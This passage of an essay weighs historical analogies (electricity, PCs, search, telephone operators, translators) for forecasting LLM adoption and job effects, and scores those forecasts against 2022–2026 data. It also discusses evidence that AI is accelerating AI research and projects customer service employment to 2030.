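Critics of the slow forecast argue that the causes of the old delays don't apply to AI. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about the thesis, sets out two arguments they might make. People had to reorganise their jobs around earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt to the job. And a few fast adopters, such as start-ups or firms willing to ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could take business from slower firms and force them to follow.

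How much these arguments shorten the delay depends on what caused it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of the 40 years for electricity, 10 were spent waiting for cheap power, 15 waiting for old buildings to wear out, and 15 learning how to reorganise the work. Software avoids the first two, which leaves 15 years. If AI advice also halved the time firms needed to reorganise, large effects would arrive in seven or eight years. Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers, but old buildings play a large role in David's account, which favours the critics.

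The history of computers supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Offices didn't have to be rebuilt around PCs, yet American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about fifteen years after the IBM PC was released. Firms needed that time to change how they managed stock, staff and suppliers.

An example in the guide supports the critics, although Narayanan and Kapoor use it to argue for slow diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, so a software update overcame what had looked like a slow-changing human habit.

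Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the barriers hardest to remove lie outside the technology. For example, air traffic control still relies on equipment designed in the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI that improves its own design could remove such barriers, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if developers build it. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research therefore matters to the dispute, even though it concerns only the invention stage.

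The fast and slow forecasts may each be right about different kinds of work. A freelance designer or a small software firm can reorganise around an LLM within weeks without asking anyone, while a hospital needs insurers, regulators and professional bodies all to agree. The slow forecast is strongest for institutions that need this kind of agreement.

### Markets and bureaucracies

In an essay on AI and social institutions for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to this choice of comparison. They argue that debates over general-purpose technologies have neglected how the Industrial Revolution also transformed the way economic and political life was organised. They compare LLMs with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies because these reorganise relationships between people.

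A price summarises what it took to make something, a census category summarises a person, and an LLM summarises an enormous body of text. Each leaves something out, and the choice of what to leave out benefits some people and harms others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers lost money and protested, but they struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that seemed purely technical.

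LLMs could cause similar disputes inside organisations. If senior officials rely on LLM summaries to judge their subordinates, subordinates can write documents to influence the summaries. An LLM might also help branches of the armed forces translate one another's jargon, but it could hide real differences in how they operate. Farrell and Shalizi, citing the essay on legal services, expect established firms to use AI to protect their positions.

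Farrell and Shalizi's argument is compatible with David's, since factories gained most from electricity after their owners reorganised the work. It also fits at least one list of general-purpose technologies, by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, who counted 24 in about ten thousand years of history, including the factory system and mass production. But Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict outcomes, and nobody has tabulated how long bureaucracies took to spread or whom they harmed. Forecasters can use the comparison mainly to decide what to measure, such as which officials or customers lose out when an LLM prepares the summaries.

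### The same data, two curves

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about AI's long-term impact mostly disagree about how history works. They wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared and were discussing AI that matches human intelligence across many tasks. They say forecasters differ over whether such intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress accelerates, stays steady or stalls, and none of these questions has a purely technical answer.

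One of their examples is the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in the history of technology, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle of an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for such a curve is

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the speed of growth, and $t_0$ is the date when $y$ reaches half the ceiling. Well before that date, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve of this kind to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

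Forecasts of generative AI adoption have the same problem. A curve drawn through the survey's figures for August 2024 and May 2026 reaches about 89% of adults in 2030 if its ceiling is 100%, and 70% if its ceiling is 70%. For August 2025, the two curves give 54.5% and 56.1%, respectively. The survey found 54.5%, but a survey of about 5,000 people can be off by nearly as much as the difference between the curves.

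Fisher and Severini are right that we can't yet choose the curve from the data, and we may never be able to for forecasts of the next century. Their argument is weaker for five-year forecasts because, regardless of our views about history, we will be able to distinguish between the two ceilings from the survey results by 2030.

### Marks on the six tests

The marks below apply to forecasts of how widely and how intensively people use LLMs at work.

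| Test | Electricity | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Partial match: records give motors' share of factory power, but not how many workers used them | Partial match: surveys counted users with nearly the same question, but not their hours |
| Same adopter and rules | Partial match: many private firms decided, but workers couldn't start alone | Partial match: employers bought most office machines, while a worker can open a chatbot |
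| Same range of use | Partial match: every industry used electricity, but each use needed its own machine | Partial match: computers did many tasks, but each needed its own program |
| Same error conditions | Mismatch: a stopped motor was obvious | Partial match: a wrong spreadsheet formula could go unnoticed, but programs didn't invent facts |
| Same feedback | Mismatch: motors didn't change in response to users' reactions | Mismatch: users' reactions didn't retrain their programs |
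| Similar pace of improvement | Mismatch: motors and power supply improved over decades | Partial match: chips improved quickly, but users had to buy new machines to benefit |

Electricity gets a weight of 0.25 and PCs 0.42, but these weights don't account for how few usable cases the class contains. Even in the list of 24, only a few technologies have good statistics on their spread, and those few aren't independent, since the internet needed computers and computers needed electricity.

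Economists also put most of these technologies on the list after they had succeeded, which breaks the selection rule. *Lab vs. Life* mentions virtual reality and 3D printing, which have mostly fallen short of high expectations so far. A proper reference class would include every technology that informed people once expected to transform most industries. Without the failures, forecasters can't use the list to estimate how likely LLMs are to have large effects, though it can suggest how long such effects might take if they come.

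The PC would have been a poor guide to how quickly individuals would take up generative AI, which reached in under four years a level of adoption that took computers nearly twenty. The histories of electricity and the PC are more useful for forecasting when organisations will redesign their work. Law firms will probably give paralegals LLMs long before they reorganise how they handle cases, and the larger effects on employment may come only after that reorganisation. An early sign of it would be firms charging a fixed price per case, since a firm that bills by the hour earns less when the work goes faster.

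## The cases compared and tested on what LLMs have done so far

The table below lists the weights given to each history. A dash means the history has no usable record of the outcome, so its weight is zero.

| Outcome | Credit scoring | Search | Trading | Feeds | Telephone | Translation | Electricity | PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own take-up | – | 0.67 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
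| Use at work (share of workers and hours) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Firms' take-up in ordinary work | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Take-up in regulated decisions | 0.58 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jobs and pay | – | – | – | – | 0.17 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Market concentration | – | 0.50 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chains of machine error | – | – | 0.42 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Time spent | – | – | – | 0.58 | – | – | – | – |
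| Opinions | – | – | – | 0.50 | – | – | – | – |
| Unequal treatment | 0.58 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Only two outcomes, use at work and jobs, have more than one admissible history. Firms' take-up in ordinary work has none, because the electricity records cover factory power and the PC records cover individual workers. Each of the other outcomes relies on a single history, which can't show how much results vary between technologies. Most of the gaps come from what people happened to record. For instance, search engines surely changed some jobs, but nobody separated those changes from everything else affecting the same occupations.

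None of the histories fully matches LLMs in range of use, feedback or pace of improvement, so none could have scored above 0.75. Averaging the histories doesn't correct for these shared mismatches. LLMs do more kinds of work than the older systems did and improve faster, so forecasts based on these histories should tend to be too low. Four years of LLM use provide a first check on this.

### Forecasts from November 2022

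The forecasts below reconstruct what a forecaster would have predicted for LLMs in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, by applying the early rate of change from each past automation episode. Most of the figures assume linear growth.

| History | Forecast for late 2026 | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Search, own take-up | About 15% of adults use an LLM on a typical day | 12% of workers used generative AI daily for work by November 2025, not counting private use |
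| PCs, use at work | Slightly over 25% of workers | 45% by May 2026 |
| Electricity, use at work | About 1% of work | 6.3% of work hours by mid-2026 |
| Telephone switching, jobs | Fewer openings for the young, while most older workers stay | Ages 22–25 down 11% in exposed occupations, with no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Machine translation, jobs and pay | Slower growth in jobs, and lower pay | Slightly slower growth, with little change in pay |
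| Search, concentration | Several competing suppliers, with one pulling ahead later | Several suppliers, with the early leader growing more slowly than a rival |
| Credit scoring, regulated decisions | Between a quarter and 60% of decisions for which an LLM product exists | No count |
| Trading, chains of error | No major accident yet, since the Flash Crash came over a decade after algorithmic trading took off | No count |
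| Feeds, time and opinions | More time where developers tune for engagement, and small shifts in opinion | No comparable measurement |

The last three rows can't be scored. The feeds also gave little warning of the specific harms that plaintiffs now allege in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

All three forecasts of use were too low. The forecast based on electricity was furthest off, although shares of factory power and shares of work hours are only loosely comparable. The forecast based on search came closest, but the search surveys counted anyone who had searched that day, while Allen's 12% counts only people who used generative AI every working day. Another 23% of workers used it at least once in the week.

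*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) suggests why neither search engines nor PCs are a good comparison alone. The study surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, and linked their answers to official records. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Search engines spread in the same way, without anyone's permission. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% did so daily. PCs are a better comparison for the additional use that came with employer support.

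#### Firms by size and sector

American firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, so some used it where the firm had not formally adopted it.

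The Census Bureau estimates that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change detectably among smaller ones.

About 34% of finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the share was 50–60%. A forecaster who had studied credit scoring might have expected finance to lag, because regulators watch it closely. The figures are still consistent with slow adoption for regulated decisions, since a bank counts as a user even if only its marketing department uses AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing.

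#### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no general collapse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group therefore fell short of keeping pace by

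$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly adjusted.

A forecaster using the telephone operator case, which has a weight of only 0.17, would have predicted this pattern well. One using the translator case would have correctly expected slower growth, but wrongly expected falling pay and more trouble for experienced workers. That may be partly because payroll records cover employees, while many of the translators whose rates fell were freelancers.

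Whether AI caused the shortfall is disputed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young Danish workers in exposed occupations, but firms that promoted chatbots changed their hiring no differently from firms that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the firms using them should have reduced hiring first. Humlum and Vestergaard also ruled out average effects larger than 2% on chatbot users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

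Firms that haven't adopted AI may also hold back on hiring because they expect to adopt it, or because they are losing business to competitors that have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that comparing adopters with other firms can miss both effects. The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

The American evidence also has problems. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller after adjusting for education and in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but that figure is more likely to overstate its effect than understate it.

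Only 2% of firms in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reported that AI had reduced their employment. A firm that hired one fewer trainee might not have counted that as a reduction.

#### Revenue of the developers

In search, the early leaders lost to Google, which then kept its position for two decades. The LLM market hasn't yet settled on a lasting leader. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would nearly triple each year relative to OpenAI's, so if it started with a third of OpenAI's revenue, it would catch up in about a year. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that Anthropic was earning around \$65 billion a year by September 2026.

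Todd's growth figures leave out Google's Gemini, so we can't calculate the revenue share of the four largest suppliers from them. They also can't show whether the current leader will stay ahead, just as a forecaster in 2001 couldn't have known whether the leader in search would.

### Hindsight and the short record

The imaginary forecaster of November 2022 was invented by someone who knows what happened next. A forecaster who had chosen the internet instead of the PC would have done much better, because the internet reached 40% of American adults in about five years, but it is easy to call the internet the natural choice in hindsight.

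Some of the evidence didn't exist in 2022. The large experiments on Facebook and X appeared in 2023 or later, and the estimate of missing translator jobs came later still. Someone actually forecasting in 2022 would probably have relied on fears about filter bubbles and predicted that chatbots would have much larger effects on politics.

Four years is also too short to test the slow histories properly. Factories needed about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, so a forecaster using that history would have expected almost no visible effect by now, as would someone who thinks LLMs will never matter much. As Todd notes, there have been no large effects on GDP or employment so far, which fits both views. Suppose the chance of seeing no large effect by now was 95% if LLMs resemble electricity, and 99% if they will never matter much. Someone who started at 50% for each view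 should now put 51% on the second.

### Customer service jobs in 2030

How will the number of customer service representatives in the United States change between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030? Much of their work is answering questions by phone or in writing, so an LLM can do a good part of it.

A case qualifies if someone counted an occupation's workers over time while machines took over some or all of their work. Telephone operators and translators qualify and keep their weights. Bank tellers and Bessen's computer-using occupations also qualify but need new marks. Both the rule and the new marks are judgments. The computer-using occupations get the PC marks with a full match for outcome, for a weight of 0.50. The tellers get a match for outcome, partial matches for adopter, error conditions and pace, and mismatches for the rest, for a weight of 0.42. Weavers qualify too, but they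 are left out because Bessen's column gives no annual rate for them. Since their numbers grew, leaving them out probably makes the forecast slightly too low.

| Case | Weight | Change over four years | Judgment behind the figure | Forecast without this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 0.58 | 0% | Uses the decade after 2010, when their number nearly stopped growing | −2% |
| Computer-using occupations | 0.50 | +7% | Treats Bessen's 1.7% a year as growth in jobs, though it is relative to other occupations | −5% |
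| Bank tellers | 0.42 | −10% | Spreads a fall of one-third evenly over 15 years and ignores the earlier growth | +2% |
| Telephone operators | 0.17 | −7% | Uses the telephone industry in the 1930s and ignores the growth of the 1920s | 0% |

The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.58(0) + 0.50(7) + 0.42(-10) + 0.17(-7)}{0.58 + 0.50 + 0.42 + 0.17} \approx -1\%$$

For every 100 representatives at work at the end of 2026, there would be about 99 at the end of 2030. The cases range from −10% to +7%. Four cases are too few to include the extremes, so a reasonable range might be −19% to +15%, though doubling the distance from the average to each end, as this does, is also a judgment.

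Dropping any one case changes the forecast by less than four points, but the forecast is less robust than this test implies because the choice of years matters more. Translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. If that fall took about five years, it implies a change of −16% over four, and using this figure lowers the forecast from −1% to −7%. The main calculation leaves out the later fall because the translators' marks apply to the years before ChatGPT. But that fall is some of the best evidence of what LLMs do to an occupation whose main task they can perform.

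Openings for young people need a separate forecast because the total number of representatives could stay almost level while employers hire very few beginners. The shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured across exposed occupations grew by four points in eleven months. At that rate, it would reach nearly 40% by the end of 2030. Extrapolating that far, and to this occupation, is a judgment that could easily be wrong.

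### AI that speeds up its own development

The most serious objection to this forecast is that none of the four technologies was much help in inventing its own successor. Engineers used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the research. If AI takes over AI research, it could soon improve faster than any of the four technologies did.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, and METR tentatively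 estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the case on trust, though a substantial acceleration seems more likely than not to be real.

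#### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must help researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. If the two matter equally,

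$$\text{speed of research} \propto L^{1/2}\,C^{1/2}$$

If $C$ stays on its old path, making research two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labor, because the labor required rises with the square of the speed. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times the labor is needed. Anthropic's staff informally reported that the company's internal models made them about twelve times as productive.

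If a tenfold gain in labor produces better models, and those models raise the gain again, progress could compound very quickly. But the same calculation also accounts for each new discovery taking more work than the last, which slows progress. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is larger, and a year of partly redacted data from one company isn't enough to tell.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by moving its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They all now think that, if nobody deliberately slows development, 2027 will likely bring a "superhuman AI researcher",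 the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their simpler methods predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods extend a recent trend, so they could all be wrong if that trend changes. The group also has to explain why its model failed to predict the acceleration, and its analysis is still preliminary.

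#### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Erdil recalls that in 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come in twenty years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

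Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments), the public, AI experts and company leaders. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of \$90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed \$100 billion by July.

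Scoring in October exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because by then a forecast for December can already have proved too low but usually can't yet have proved too high. For instance, Todd's own median forecast of \$225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of the year may still prove too optimistic. But the misses in mathematics are too large for the timing to explain.

Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their group's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

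Forecasts about society held up best. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They underestimated use at work, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. But even if that share doubled, most work would remain unchanged.

#### What faster AI would change

The evidence from Anthropic bears directly on what LLMs will be able to do and how soon, but only indirectly on how many firms will use them. The share of American firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, while Anthropic's progress was doubling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the usual explanation, that organisations take much longer to change than models do.

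For jobs, both kinds of evidence matter. Let $q$ be the probability that AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and $h$ the share of customer service jobs that firms would then eliminate by the end of 2030. If such AI doesn't arrive, keep the forecast of −1% from the four histories. Then

$$\text{forecast} = (1-q)(-1\%) - q\,h$$

The AI Futures Project's range supplies $q$. The two values of $h$ are judgments about how quickly firms would respond.

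| | Firms eliminate 10% of jobs | Firms eliminate 50% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ = 35% | −4% | −18% |
| $q$ = 65% | −7% | −33% |

Going from the bottom of the group's range to the top lowers the forecast by 3 points if firms respond slowly and by 15 if they respond quickly. Going from a slow to a quick response lowers it by 14 points at the bottom of the range and by 26 at the top. Even someone who accepts the case for acceleration therefore needs to know how quickly firms would respond. AI that outperforms every expert might also help them respond faster.

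*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in reorganising their operations around it, were more likely to report that it had reduced their employment. Once both were accounted for, the number of tasks for which workers used AI was not significantly linked to job cuts. The working paper reports correlations, so other differences between the firms could explain them. The results still suggest that a forecaster looking for early signs of job losses in customer service should pay more attention to how many companies rebuild their service departments around LLMs than to how many representatives have used one.
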